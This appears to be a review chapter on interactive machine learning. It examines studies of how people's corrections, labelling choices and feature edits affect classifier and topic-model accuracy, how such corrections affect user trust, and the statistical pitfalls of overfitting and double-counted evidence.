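*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes explanatory debugging, an approach that gives people more control and lets them watch the results. The prototype, EluciDebug, used a naive Bayes classifier to sort messages about hockey and baseball. It showed which words had influenced each prediction, and users could add words, remove them, or drag a bar to change a word's importance.

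EluciDebug also keeps these changes from losing influence as the user labels more messages. Suppose a user's adjustment adds ten imaginary occurrences of "Canadian" to five real ones in the hockey messages. If new labels raise the real count to 20, the program raises the imaginary count to 40, so the adjustment keeps the same relative influence.

The experiment involved 77 people with little or no programming experience. The classifier started with only ten labelled messages, and participants had 1,185 unlabelled ones to work on. Everyone worked for 30 minutes, 40 people with the full version and 37 with a version that showed no explanations and accepted only labels.

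| | Full version | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled (average) | 47 | 182 |
| Changes to words (average) | 61 | None possible |
| F1 with a small set of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The full version produced more accurate classifiers than the other version when the classifiers used a small set of words. In the full version, users controlled this set, which grew from ten words to about 36. In the other version, the program reselected the ten most informative words after every label. That limit reduced the second group's accuracy, because ten words can't capture much of what 182 labelled messages contain. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers on all the words, the classifiers from people who had only labelled messages were more accurate.

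The retrained classifiers used only the labels, not the participants' changes to words. The result therefore shows that a classifier learned more from 182 labels than from 47, as expected. It doesn't show that the changes to words would harm a classifier that uses every word.

With the small set of words, F1 rose by 0.34 percentage points per action in the full version, compared with 0.16 for people who could only add labels. The labels-only group was never ahead after the same number of actions, even with all the words. It finished ahead because its members labelled almost four times as many messages in the same half-hour.

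Both results fit the idea that correction helps by supplying information the data lack. Ten labeled messages contain few of the words that distinguish hockey from baseball, and people can supply many more. As people label more messages, the model can learn those words from the messages themselves. Labeling was quick in this experiment because a person can tell hockey from baseball in a few seconds. If an analyst had to read a long insurance file to assign each label, or had only a handful of arson reports, suggesting words would probably help more than labeling.

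People who used the full version also scored higher on a test of how the classifier worked (15.8 out of 24, compared with 10.4). Part of the gap may be due to a list of important words, which they could see during the test, as they could in the program, and the other group couldn't. Participants with higher test scores tended to have more accurate classifiers, but the correlation was modest (0.28). It also combined the two groups, so it may partly reflect one group doing better on both measures.

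### Should a person or an algorithm choose what to label?

An analyst can also contribute by choosing which items to label. *Comparing Visual-Interactive Labeling with Active Learning* (Bernard, Hutter and colleagues, 2018) compared the choices of 16 people with those of 16 active-learning strategies. The participants, who all had expertise in visualization, data mining or machine learning, saw images of handwritten digits as points on a projection and clicked on the ones they wanted to label. The program then supplied the correct label, so only the choice of images mattered. The researchers scored the choices by the average accuracy of five small classifiers.

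People did better than active learning at the start. With two digits to tell apart, their choices led to an accuracy of 0.96 after 20 labels, compared with 0.85 for active learning. With ten digits, the accuracies were 0.42 and 0.35. Both were well below the 0.70 that the researchers reached with a program that tried every image and picked the one that improved accuracy most. That method works only if the correct labels are already known.

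Active learning performs poorly at first because it relies on the classifier's uncertainty estimates, which are unreliable when there are almost no labels. It may take a long time to find an example of every digit, whereas a person looking at the map can see separate groups and take one image from each. In a longer run without people, active learning needed about 50 labels before it did better than even random selection.

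The comparison favored people in one respect, because all 16 strategies that Bernard and colleagues tested relied on the predictions of classifiers. Some active-learning methods instead pick items from dense parts of the data, which is roughly what many participants did by eye, and the researchers describe such methods as promising when there are no labels yet. The early advantage may therefore have come from the map, which an algorithm could also use, rather than from anything only a person could contribute.

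In a second test, participants had to assign the labels themselves, with only five minutes to label all ten digits. This time, active learning produced more accurate classifiers. People who could draw a loop around a group of images and label them all at once labelled about 450 on average, far more than people using any other method, but many of these images were nearly identical and gave the classifiers too little new information. Some participants also spent so long selecting and checking large groups that they never labelled some of the digits.

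*Interactive visual labelling versus active learning* (Chegini, Bernard and colleagues, 2020), a smaller follow-up, found that people did better than active learning with all three displays it tested. Nine people familiar with machine learning chose images of four digits and, in a separate task, countries for a classifier that sorted them by income group. They had no time limit, the program again supplied the correct labels, and each session ended after 30 labels. These conditions favour people, because active learning had struggled at this early stage in the previous experiment. An analyst could reasonably choose the first few dozen items from a map and then let the algorithm choose the rest, although neither experiment tested that combination.

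### Letting a program play the user

Testing a steering method with people is slow, and no two people make the same moves, so *Evaluating Semantic Interaction on Word Embeddings via Simulation* uses a program to simulate the user. The study tests whether steering works better when documents are represented by word counts or by embeddings.

The researchers started with documents that already had category labels, such as messages about cars and motorcycles. In each round, the program picked five documents from each category and moved the two sets to opposite corners of the map. The model then adjusted its weights to fit those moves. The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each document's category from its three nearest neighbours under the new weights and calculating how many predictions were correct. The table gives the average accuracy after the last round and the accuracy of always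 guessing the larger category, calculated from the category sizes.

| Categories | Embeddings | Word counts | Always guessing the larger category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and motorcycles | 0.921 | 0.497 | 0.503 |
| Two religious discussion groups | 0.829 | 0.576 | 0.612 |
| Mac and PC hardware | 0.895 | 0.511 | 0.506 |
| Papers from two visualization conferences | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.572 |

Embeddings were far better than word counts on three tasks and about equal on the easiest. On those three tasks, every move was correct, but the steered model that used word counts couldn't use that information and did no better than guessing. Its final accuracy was also lower than its average over all the rounds, so the later moves didn't help.

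However, the researchers compressed the word counts for the whole vocabulary into 300 numbers to match the length of the embeddings. This put the word counts at a disadvantage, because unrelated words had to share a number and therefore a weight. ForceSPIRE gives each keyword its own importance value, so the results may underestimate how well systems like it respond to steering.

A simulated user with perfect knowledge can show what a model learns from good corrections, but not whether people would make them. This program knew the categories in advance, never misplaced a document and always used the same two corners. A real analyst may still be working out the categories, and she may change her mind halfway through or move a document just to make room. The display can also mislead her, whereas the program didn't use it. The test also didn't measure whether a better model leads to better analysis,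 because the program drew no conclusions.

A designer who tests methods only with simulated, perfect corrections might even choose the wrong one. Of the four methods that Das and colleagues tested with unlabelled messages, generalised expectation was the second best with ideal words but the worst with suggestions from real people.

### What current models already know

The classifiers in these experiments relied entirely on their training examples and users' input. A current language model already associates paraffin with arson, so the analyst would gain little by pointing out the connection. But it can't use the fact that the haulage firm owns Norwell Storage unless a document or a person supplies it. If correction still works by filling gaps in what a model has learned, analysts should now gain most from adding private or local knowledge, and less from the general hints that helped a classifier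 with 24 training messages.

The 2026 studies of AdaLens and HiLSVA don't test this prediction, because neither measured whether participants' corrections made the agents' output more accurate. Researchers could test it by giving experts a set of cases with known answers and running the agent with and without the experts' corrections. They would need to score general hints separately from facts that were unavailable to the model, since an average over both could hide a large benefit from only one of them.

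## Why can correction make the model worse?

Correction can make a model worse by removing information the model was using or by making it more confident than the evidence justifies. In either case, the score on the analyst's screen may still rise, so she may believe she is improving the model.

### When only the visible score improves

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested this with 25 people who had taken a machine learning course or built models. The participants tried to improve a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, trained on 400 reviews with about 6,460 words and short phrases as features.

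Each participant judged 56 words, which the program chose because they looked most informative in the training data. For each word, the screen showed ten snippets from reviews and the classifier's scores with and without the word, both measured on a development set of 100 reviews. If the participant called the word irrelevant, the program removed it and retrained the classifier. The researchers then tested the first and last versions of the classifier on 2,500 reviews that were not used in the feedback.

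They measured performance with F1, as Das and colleagues did. It combines precision, the share of reviews labelled positive that really are positive, with recall, the share of positive reviews that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 score of 0.64, below their ordinary average of 0.7, because F1 penalises a large gap between the two.

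| | Average F1 before | Average F1 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set (100 reviews) | 0.767 | 0.807 | +0.040 |
| Test set (2,500 reviews) | 0.774 | 0.763 | −0.011 |

On the reviews that supplied the feedback, the classifiers improved. On new reviews, they did not.

A development set of 100 reviews gives very noisy feedback. If a classifier is right 77% of the time, its score on 100 reviews has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of about 4 percentage points. That is as large as the whole improvement on the development set. The two scores that participants compared for each word differed by 0.04 to 0.05 on average. Removing one word from 6,460 features should rarely change the score that much, so most of these differences were probably due to chance.

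Choosing between noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose an analyst tries ten versions of a classifier, each correct 77% of the time. If their chance errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 83% on 100 reviews, and she will pick it because of luck. Versions that differ by one word make many of the same mistakes, so in practice the winner's score would still be too high, but by less.

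However, the participants did not simply follow the scores. They removed 28 words on average, but the scores favoured removing only 14 of those, so they agreed with the scores on only about 30 of the 56 words. They relied more on whether a word sounded positive or negative. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, which even a slight lean towards lucky scores could produce, but the experiment doesn't separate overfitting from the effect of removing useful words.

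The participants could also contribute less than the people in the feature feedback experiments by Das and colleagues, who could suggest words and phrases that the classifier lacked. These participants could only keep or remove the 56 words that the program had selected because they seemed most useful. Removing half of them was a risky way to improve the classifier, regardless of the scores.

### Was there real harm?

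The average fall on the test set was small, and Wu and colleagues found that it was not statistically significant (p = 0.230, with a 95% interval for the average change that included zero). The study is therefore stronger evidence that correction did not improve the model than that it made the model worse.

But the printed numbers are inconsistent. The article gives an average change of −0.011 and a standard deviation of 0.019 across the 25 participants. That implies a standard error of 0.019/√25, or 0.0038, and a 95% interval from about −0.018 to −0.004, which excludes zero. The interval would include zero only if the standard deviation were about 0.028 or more.

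The significance test doesn't resolve the conflict. It compares the ranks of the changes, so its result can differ from an interval for the average, but the reported interval was also for the average. One of the printed figures may be wrong. Either way, a substantial average improvement is unlikely, and the only doubt is whether the participants did slight damage or none.

Some participants did end up with a better classifier. Wu and colleagues looked for what set these participants apart, including how many words they kept and the order in which they saw the words, but found no explanation. Even these participants' scores rose and fell along the way, so someone who stopped after 40 words might have had a worse classifier than someone who stopped after 30.

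### What happens with more data and other models

Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations to test whether the result was specific to this task. Some simulated users judged words only by how positive or negative they were, some only by the development score, and some by a mixture that matched the real participants' choices. The simulations covered film reviews, tweets and emails, with three kinds of small classifier. Each simulated user continued until the program had rejected 1,000 changes in a row, so fatigue could not explain a poor result.

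The simulations included strategies other than deleting words. In one, the user replaced a word with longer phrases, since "destroy the movie" is a clearer sign of a bad review than "destroy". In another, the user changed features until the classifier correctly labeled the document it had misclassified most badly. None of the strategies had a reliable effect on average, and neither did any of the three ways of judging words.

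The amount of data did make a difference:

| Labelled items | Training set | Development set | Average effect on test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | Positive |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | No clear effect |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | Negative |

This fits the idea that corrections help when they fill gaps in the data. A noisy development set is not the only problem, because the average effect was worse with 1,000 development items, even though the scores were far more reliable. Most of the features used by a classifier trained on 4,000 items are probably useful, so a user who removes features is likely to discard useful ones.

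Feature selection did not work well on small datasets either. In a pilot with only five training items, the simulated users helped on average, but the classifiers remained about as good as guessing. With strong regularisation, which forces a model to stay simple, the users' changes also raised the score, but only because the model was so poor to begin with.

The simulations don't closely reproduce the study with people. In the simulations, correction slightly improved classifiers for film reviews (p = 0.044) and made them worse for tweets and emails, and its average effect with 400 training items was positive. The study's participants also worked with film reviews and 400 training items, but they did not improve their classifiers. The simulation averages cover several kinds of classifier and strategy, so they don't directly contradict the study, but they are a reason not to treat the small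 loss in the study as a general rule.

Wu and colleagues write that they are not claiming interactive machine learning fails. Their study covers one kind of correction, keeping or removing text features, and the main task was an artificial one that participants had no personal reason to care about. Participants saw scores and snippets but no explanation of how the classifier worked. The program applied every decision in full, when it could have treated each one as a suggestion and weighed it against the data. The classifiers were small and of a kind that predates language models.

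### Feedback from data the analyst has not used

To avoid fitting the model to the development set, an analyst needs feedback from data she hasn't already used to choose changes. A test set can provide this feedback only once, because it is no longer unseen data after she uses its score to change the model.

Using fresh data for every decision would avoid this but require too much labelling. With 100 new reviews for each of the 56 words, someone would have to label 5,600 reviews, 14 times as many as the classifier had for training. The analyst would probably do better to train the classifier on those reviews. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that labelling more data may be a better use of people's time than picking features.

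They suggest a less demanding option, a reusable holdout, which limits how much each test reveals about the held-back data so that people can test against the same data repeatedly with less risk of overfitting. They did not try it with their participants. It would protect only against scores that are high by chance. If the analyst removes useful words because they sound neutral to her, a more reliable score could help her notice the mistake, but only if she paid attention to it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the participants rated the importance of the scores at 1.96, compared with 4.24 for their own knowledge of the words.

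### Counting the same evidence twice

An analyst can overfit a model even without a development score, by feeding its own findings back into it. She sees a pattern in the display, comes to believe it, and enters it as her own knowledge. The program then counts the same evidence twice. The immediate damage is to the model, though the pattern may also mislead her conclusions.

Suppose a model rates how suspicious each fire is, and it estimates from its training data that night fires score 0.4 points higher than other fires. The standard error is 0.2, so the estimate is 2.0 standard errors from zero. If night made no difference, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero, in either direction, about one time in 22.

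The analyst sees this on a chart and tells the program that night fires are more suspicious by about 0.4 points. If the program treats her statement as an independent estimate of equal quality, it averages the two. The effect stays at 0.4, but the standard error falls to 0.2/√2, or 0.14:

| Times the program counts the evidence | Effect | Standard error | Effect in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
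| Once | 0.4 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Twice | 0.4 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| Four times | 0.4 | 0.10 | 4.0 |

After the second count, the program would calculate that chance would produce such an effect only about one time in 200, although nobody has examined another fire. The smaller standard error would have been correct if the analyst had based her estimate on a separate set of fires, but the program can't distinguish the two cases from the number she enters.

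Many models pull uncertain estimates towards zero to limit the effect of chance, and the extra confidence can make predictions worse by weakening that pull. For example, a model that assumes most effects lie within about 0.2 of zero would halve the original estimate, from 0.4 to 0.2. If it counted the evidence twice, it would reduce the estimate only to about 0.27. If the true effect is 0.1, the error grows from 0.1 to about 0.17.

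Language-model agents could make the same mistake. If HiLSVA reports a doubtful finding and the user repeats it as feedback, HiLSVA could report it again with the maximum confidence score but no new evidence.

### Working out what the analyst added

To avoid double counting, Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) propose letting the analyst see what the model has learned and then subtracting its influence from her answer (*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*). Never showing her what the model has learned would also avoid double counting, but it would defeat the purpose of a visual interface.

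One program shows the user the model's estimate of the probability that a word is relevant, and the user replies with her own estimate. The program assumes that she combined the displayed estimate with her own knowledge according to the rules of probability. It can then recover what she added by dividing the odds in her answer by the displayed odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% means odds of 4.

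Suppose the display gives "paraffin" an 80% chance of being relevant, or odds of 4 to 1. If the analyst also answers 80%, dividing her odds by the display's gives 4/4 = 1, so her answer adds no information. A program that treated her answer as independent would instead multiply the odds, giving 4 × 4 = 16, or a 94% chance.

| Analyst's answer after seeing 80% | Result if the program treats it as independent | Result with the user model |
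|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% |

The top row may be the most troubling. The analyst lowered the estimate from 80% to 50%, so she clearly has doubts. Without the user model, the program would treat her answer as neutral and leave the estimate unchanged.

Daee and colleagues tested the method with 48 students and researchers and analyzed the results from 45 of them. Participants judged how relevant each of 70 keywords was for predicting the star ratings Amazon customers gave kitchen products. The model was a linear regression, trained on 500 reviews and tested on 4,649. Twenty-two participants had sliders that started at the model's estimates, while the other 23 had sliders that started at zero.

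| | Average squared error on the test reviews |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.835 |
| Feedback from people who did not see the estimates | 1.749 |
| Feedback from people who saw the estimates | 1.744 |
| The same feedback, corrected with the user model | 1.705 |

The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people who had seen the estimates. But their uncorrected feedback had already achieved about 70% of the total reduction in error, so double use of data reduced the benefit of feedback here without making the model worse than before. The practical gain was also small, since the typical error fell from about 1.35 stars to 1.32 with uncorrected feedback and 1.31 with the correction.

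There is some evidence that the displayed estimates influenced people's answers. The answers of people who saw the estimates had an average correlation of 0.46 with them, compared with 0.33 for people who did not. For "recommend", which the model estimated was 16% likely to be relevant, people who saw that figure answered 74% on average and the others 84%. This keyword was one of the ten, out of 70, with the strongest evidence of a difference, so the example alone proves little.

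On average, the correction also helped the 12 people who said they had considered the estimates more than the ten who said they mostly hadn't, as expected if it was removing double-counted evidence. Applying it to feedback from people who had never seen the estimates would have tested this further. If it had improved their feedback too, some of its benefit would have had another cause.

The method depends on how people use what they see. If an analyst ignores the display and happens to answer 80% from her own experience, the program will wrongly treat her answer as adding no new information. Daee and colleagues acknowledge that people don't combine evidence so neatly, and that a slider's starting position may influence their answers. They also tested only one round of feedback, whereas an analyst steering a map may react to dozens of updates.

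### Small actions with large effects

A correction can also change more than the analyst intended, which researchers call instability. She might remove a few words from a topic to tidy it up and find that the program has rearranged other topics she was happy with.

Crisan and Correll (2021), in *User Ex Machina*, simulated ten kinds of action on topic models to find which had the largest effects. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, the standard method, on 9,160 Reuters news articles that people had sorted by subject.

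| Stage | Simulated actions |
|---|---|
| Preparing the text | Ignore fewer common words such as "and", or none; ignore additional words; remove rare words; remove very frequent words; stop treating forms such as "juice" and "juicing" as one word; remove documents |
| Fitting the model | Change the number of topics |
| Adjusting the result | Merge topics; split a topic |

They compared each of 167 runs with a baseline, using eight measures of how well the topics matched the known subjects and how clearly they separated the documents. The impact of an action was the average size of the change:

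impact = (|change in measure 1| + … + |change in measure 8|) / 8

If an action lowered two measures by 0.2 each and left the others unchanged, its impact would be 0.4/8 = 0.05. The formula uses the size of each change but not its direction, so a large impact could be an improvement or a loss.

Removing every word that appeared in fewer than 10% of the articles had the largest impact, 0.19. Keeping different forms of a word separate had an impact of 0.01, and removing words that appeared in more than 75% of articles had almost none. Changing the number of topics had less impact than Crisan and Correll expected, unless the change was drastic, such as asking for seven topics when the articles covered about 65 subjects.

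An analyst could easily think of removing rare words as routine cleanup. In her collection of 400 news reports, a 10% threshold would remove any word that appeared in fewer than 40. "Paraffin" might appear in 12 reports and the haulage firm's name in 25, so the program would discard both before looking for topics.

The ranking partly reflects how extreme each simulated action was. A 10% threshold removes a large part of the vocabulary, while splitting one topic does not change the others, and Crisan and Correll say that deleting so many words is not common practice. The ranking also depends on the collection. On 10,000 titles and abstracts of COVID-19 research, removing very frequent words had the greatest impact, perhaps because the papers shared so much vocabulary. Those papers had no subject labels, so the researchers could measure how much the model changed but not whether it got better.

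On the Reuters articles, nearly all the effects on quality were negative. This doesn't show that an analyst's corrections would usually do harm, because the simulated actions were mostly random and the researchers had already used some of the same measures to tune the baseline, which left more room to make the model worse than to improve it. An analyst would have reasons for her corrections, such as splitting a topic because it mixes arson with football. She would also make a series of changes, whereas each run tested only one.

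The display may lead an analyst to miss a serious change or worry about a trivial one. Crisan and Correll drew typical charts of the models before and after each action. The top words of the largest topics often stayed much the same, even when the smaller topics had changed. In other cases, the program renumbered the topics or listed different words in its summary chart, which looked dramatic although the grouping of documents had barely changed.

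### When the model does what the analyst asked

The model might also fail to reflect an analyst's correction. This is poor adherence, which is separate from instability because a model can make exactly the change she asked for and also change other things.

Kumar and colleagues measured adherence by dividing the change the user got by the change she asked for. A score of 1 means the change matched the request exactly, and a negative score means the model changed in the opposite direction. In their test with the word "injustice", if the aim was first place, the constraint moved the word 404 of the 1,034 places needed, for a score of 0.39, compared with 1 for the prior.

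A model can adhere closely to a user's corrections without getting better. In one simulation, users who knew the articles' correct categories tried to improve the topics. The table shows what happened when they asked for a new topic. Coherence measures how strongly a topic's top words go together in Wikipedia, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| System | Adherence | Average change in coherence |
|---|---|---|
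| Constraints | 0.81 | −0.0007 |
| Priors, first version | 0.98 | −0.0011 |
| Priors, second version | 1.00 | −0.0013 |

The systems that followed the request more closely lost more coherence, but the losses were tiny, and other kinds of request gave different patterns. Coherence also doesn't measure whether a topic is useful. An analyst might need a topic that joins a haulage firm, a storage company and a series of fires, even if those words rarely appear together in Wikipedia.

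Mistaken requests are the greater danger, because a large prior can make the display seem to confirm an idea that the data don't support. If the model follows a request only weakly, the result could warn the analyst, but only if the program shows why it didn't comply. Kumar and colleagues leave open how a system should do this.

People notice these problems to different degrees. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked 100 people to organise documents using one of three interactive topic models. They most disliked slow updates, followed by poor adherence, where the model didn't apply their changes as they had asked. They disagreed about instability, which some liked when it brought up interesting information. A designer who relied on user satisfaction would therefore make the program update quickly and follow corrections closely, which wouldn't necessarily make the model more accurate.

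### Previews and undo

A preview seems the natural remedy for unexpected side effects. Before the analyst removes rare words, the program could fit the new model in the background and show her which reports would change topic, including those in topics she isn't looking at. Crisan and Correll recommend calculating the impact of an action in advance and warning the user if it is large, but they did not test such a warning with people.

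In *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation*, Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues (2020) tested previews in a system that recommends news articles. When users moved the mouse over the "like" button, the system showed how their recommendations would change if they clicked. One version highlighted new articles in yellow and crossed out those that would disappear. The researchers compared previews with updates after each click, updates after every three likes, and no updates.

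People preferred having the preview and seeing the changes highlighted, and they became more selective about what they liked. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that this may lead to more accurate recommendations. That doesn't necessarily follow, because people can choose more carefully and still choose badly. The preview also covered only a short list of recommendations. On a map of 400 reports, the analyst would need a summary of what moved, or she would miss most of the changes.

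The usefulness of a preview depends on the evidence behind it. Participants in the film review experiment had a kind of preview because they saw the classifier's score with and without each word before they decided, but it didn't help them on average. A better preview would show the range of scores that chance could produce, along with the documents whose labels would change. Previews for topic models should also account for chance, because fitting the same model twice to the same documents can give different topics. The program could refit the unchanged model a few times and compare the differences between those fits with the effect of the analyst's action.

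Undo is useful when a problem appears only later. It has to restore the whole state of the model, including any weights, constraints and stored notes, and preferably the layout. ForceSPIRE's undo does not fully restore the layout, while HiLSVA's saved states include the whole display. The tornado demonstration shows that undo can work smoothly, but not that it leads to more accurate models.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a program could automatically backtrack and reconsider earlier decisions that conflict with later ones, though they did not build this. Any form of undo still needs a reliable way to choose which version to restore. If the analyst saves all 56 versions of a classifier and returns to the one with the highest development score, she is again likely to choose one that scored well by chance. She could use the development set to choose a version, then compare it with the original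 on the test set. If the original does better, she should discard her changes and go back to it.

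## Does correcting a model change how far people trust it?

An analyst who corrects a classifier gains some control over it, which may make her more willing to use it. But she also handles its mistakes one by one, which may make them easier to remember than its successes. Correcting a model could therefore raise or lower her trust in it. Experiments have found some evidence for both effects, partly because participants did different tasks.

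### Adjusting a forecast

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people a little control over an algorithm's forecasts would reduce it. Participants predicted how each of 20 high-school students had ranked, from 0 to 100, on a maths test, using nine facts about the student. They earned more money for more accurate forecasts.

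Participants could make their own forecasts or use those of a statistical model. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 points on average, and varied how much people could change its forecasts if they chose to use it.

| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (288 people)** | |
| None | 32% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
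| Up to 10 points on every forecast | 76% |
| **Second experiment (816 people)** | |
| None | 47% |
| Up to 10 points on every forecast | 71% |
| Up to 5 points | 71% |
| Up to 2 points | 68% |

Some increase is reasonable, because anyone who can adjust a forecast can also leave it alone. But a change of two points could at best cut the model's average error from 17.5 to 15.5, and almost as many people chose the model when they could make only this small change as when they could make a much larger one. People seem to have wanted some say in the forecast without caring much how large it was.

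People who could make changes also produced more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used the model; the changes themselves helped little. In a third experiment, with 818 people, those who had to accept the model's forecasts in the first round did better than those who could change them freely.

The third experiment also comes closest to measuring trust. After the first round, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, but not significantly more confident in it. By the end of the experiment, they had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. For the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it. However, the second group had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had learned how large the model's errors were but not how large their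 own would have been.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, gave 280 people the same choice in a different task, predicting hourly bike rentals. People were again more willing to use the model when they could adjust it. Some participants also saw response curves showing how the model used each input, such as temperature or time of day. The curves had no significant effect on whether people chose the model.

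The benefit of control is therefore fairly well established, but this control differs from steering. These participants changed individual forecasts, not the model, so adjusting the forecast for one student had no effect on the next. Choosing the model also measures reliance rather than trust, since someone might prefer an adjustable forecast because she distrusts the model and wants to be able to overrule it. The effect isn't specific to algorithms. In another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, the option to make small changes raised the share of people who used another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, about as large an increase as for the algorithm.

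### Correcting a face detector

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan studied people who corrected a system's mistakes directly. They showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. A program had supposedly drawn a box around every human face, but the researchers had drawn the boxes themselves to control the errors. Some boxes surrounded objects that weren't faces, and some faces had no box.

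Everyone saw 18 photographs with errors, so overall accuracy was always 80%. Only the timing of the errors varied. Accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the third for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

About half the participants corrected the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The others only said whether each result was right or wrong. Everyone estimated the system's accuracy after each round and rated their trust at the end.

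The people who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less (p < 0.01 for both). The researchers had expected people to gain trust if the system improved after their feedback, but found no sign of this. People who made corrections trusted the system less whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The effects were modest. Correction accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in accuracy estimates and 5% of the variation in trust.

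The trust score averaged people's agreement with three statements: that the system performed reliably, that its results were as good as a highly competent person's, and that it was easy to follow. The first statement is close to a question about accuracy and the last is about understanding, so the two results may overlap more than one would expect from their names.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors made the errors more memorable, since people had to stop and fix a wrong box but could pass quickly over a correct one. Suppose someone remembers all 18 photographs she corrected but only half of the 72 that were right. She remembers 36 successes and 18 failures, so the system seems to be right 67% of the time instead of 80%. If she had remembered half of each, her estimate would have been accurate.

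The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test what people remembered. They also suggest that participants may have found the extra work annoying, which could lower their opinion of the system without affecting their memory.

A more serious problem is that the researchers told only the correctors that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly updated. They told the other group that their answers would go to the research team afterwards. The correctors may have trusted the system less because they had fixed its errors, or because they expected it to learn and kept seeing the same kinds of mistake.

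People who saw accuracy rise were more likely than those who saw it stay constant to agree that the system used their feedback correctly. Correctors still trusted the system less even when its accuracy rose, which is some evidence against disappointment as the explanation. But with about 25 people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between rising and constant accuracy in how much trust correctors lost.

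### Separating correction from the promise of learning

A later paper by the same team, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), separates the two factors. In its first experiment, some people corrected the boxes and others only judged them right or wrong. Within each group, the researchers told some people that the system was learning from them and told the rest only that their answers would go to researchers afterwards. The system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

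Only some of the data from the experiment's 107 participants was new. The researchers reused the 2020 data for people who had seen constant accuracy and collected new data for the two missing combinations: people who made corrections without being promised that the system would learn, and people who only judged the boxes but believed the system was learning.

The two studies found effects on different measures:

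| Effect of correcting the boxes | 2020 (153 people) | 2026, first experiment (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Lower | No significant difference |
| Perceived change over the rounds | No significant difference | More negative |
| Trust | Lower | No significant difference |

The abstract of the 2026 paper nevertheless reports that correction lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. The paper's first experiment doesn't support that claim, because neither difference was significant and the system never improved. The claim fits the 2020 study much better, although that study has a confound.

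The result for estimated accuracy narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The paper gives a p-value of 0.050, but the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.057. The result for perceived change was only just significant, with a p-value slightly under 0.05. The two pieces of evidence are therefore almost equally strong, and neither would justify much confidence by itself.

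The experiment did not detect an effect on trust, but with 107 people it had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting one as large as the effect in 2020. Correction may still lower trust, but this experiment doesn't provide the independent confirmation that the 2020 result needs.

Telling people that the system was learning made no significant difference to any measure. This weakens the idea that broken promises caused the effect in 2020, though perhaps not by much, because some participants probably never believed the promise. Those who heard it gave an average answer of 4.71 out of 7, only a little above neutral, when asked whether the system used their feedback correctly.

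Reusing data from the original study also makes one of the comparisons less reliable. Comparing everyone who made corrections with everyone who didn't is reasonably fair, because each side contains one group from the original study and one new group. But testing whether correction matters more when people expect the system to learn requires comparing the two original groups with the two new ones. If different kinds of people took part the second time, that could hide an effect or create a false one.

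### Are some errors more a matter of opinion?

The other two experiments in the 2026 paper used text. A small classifier, trained on textbooks, labeled each passage as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had most influenced the label. Participants read three rounds of 15 passages. The classifier was right on 80% of the passages in each round and never changed.

An experiment with 144 crowdworkers and a repeat with 94 computer science students both found no significant effect of feedback on trust or estimated accuracy. One group gave the system no feedback, as far as they knew. A second corrected its answers and rated the highlighted words, and a third also replaced those words with the ones they considered most relevant. The researchers told the second and third groups that the system was learning.

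Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differed from those of the face experiments because the feedback was more subjective. Whether a face appears in a certain part of a photograph is a matter of fact, so a wrong box is plainly a mistake, but people can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a passage as history. If they are right, choosing words feels more like bringing the system closer to one's own way of thinking than like correcting its mistakes.

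The idea is reasonable, but the experiments don't isolate subjectivity. They also differ in several other ways:

- **Medium:** photographs in one case, text in the other.
- **Action:** drawing and deleting boxes takes more effort than correcting a category or clicking on words.
- **Explanations:** the text system showed the words behind its answer, while the face detector gave no reasons.
- **Length:** people reviewed 90 photographs in about 11 minutes, or 45 passages in 19 to 24 minutes.

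The results from the group that only corrected the classifier's answers fit the explanation especially poorly. The passages came from either a history textbook or a computer science textbook, so those corrections were as objective as corrections to a face box. If fixing objective errors lowers trust, this group should have trusted the system less than the group that gave no feedback, but there was no significant difference. Rating the words might have offset the effect, or the amount of work may matter more than subjectivity, since changing a category takes far less effort than redrawing a box.

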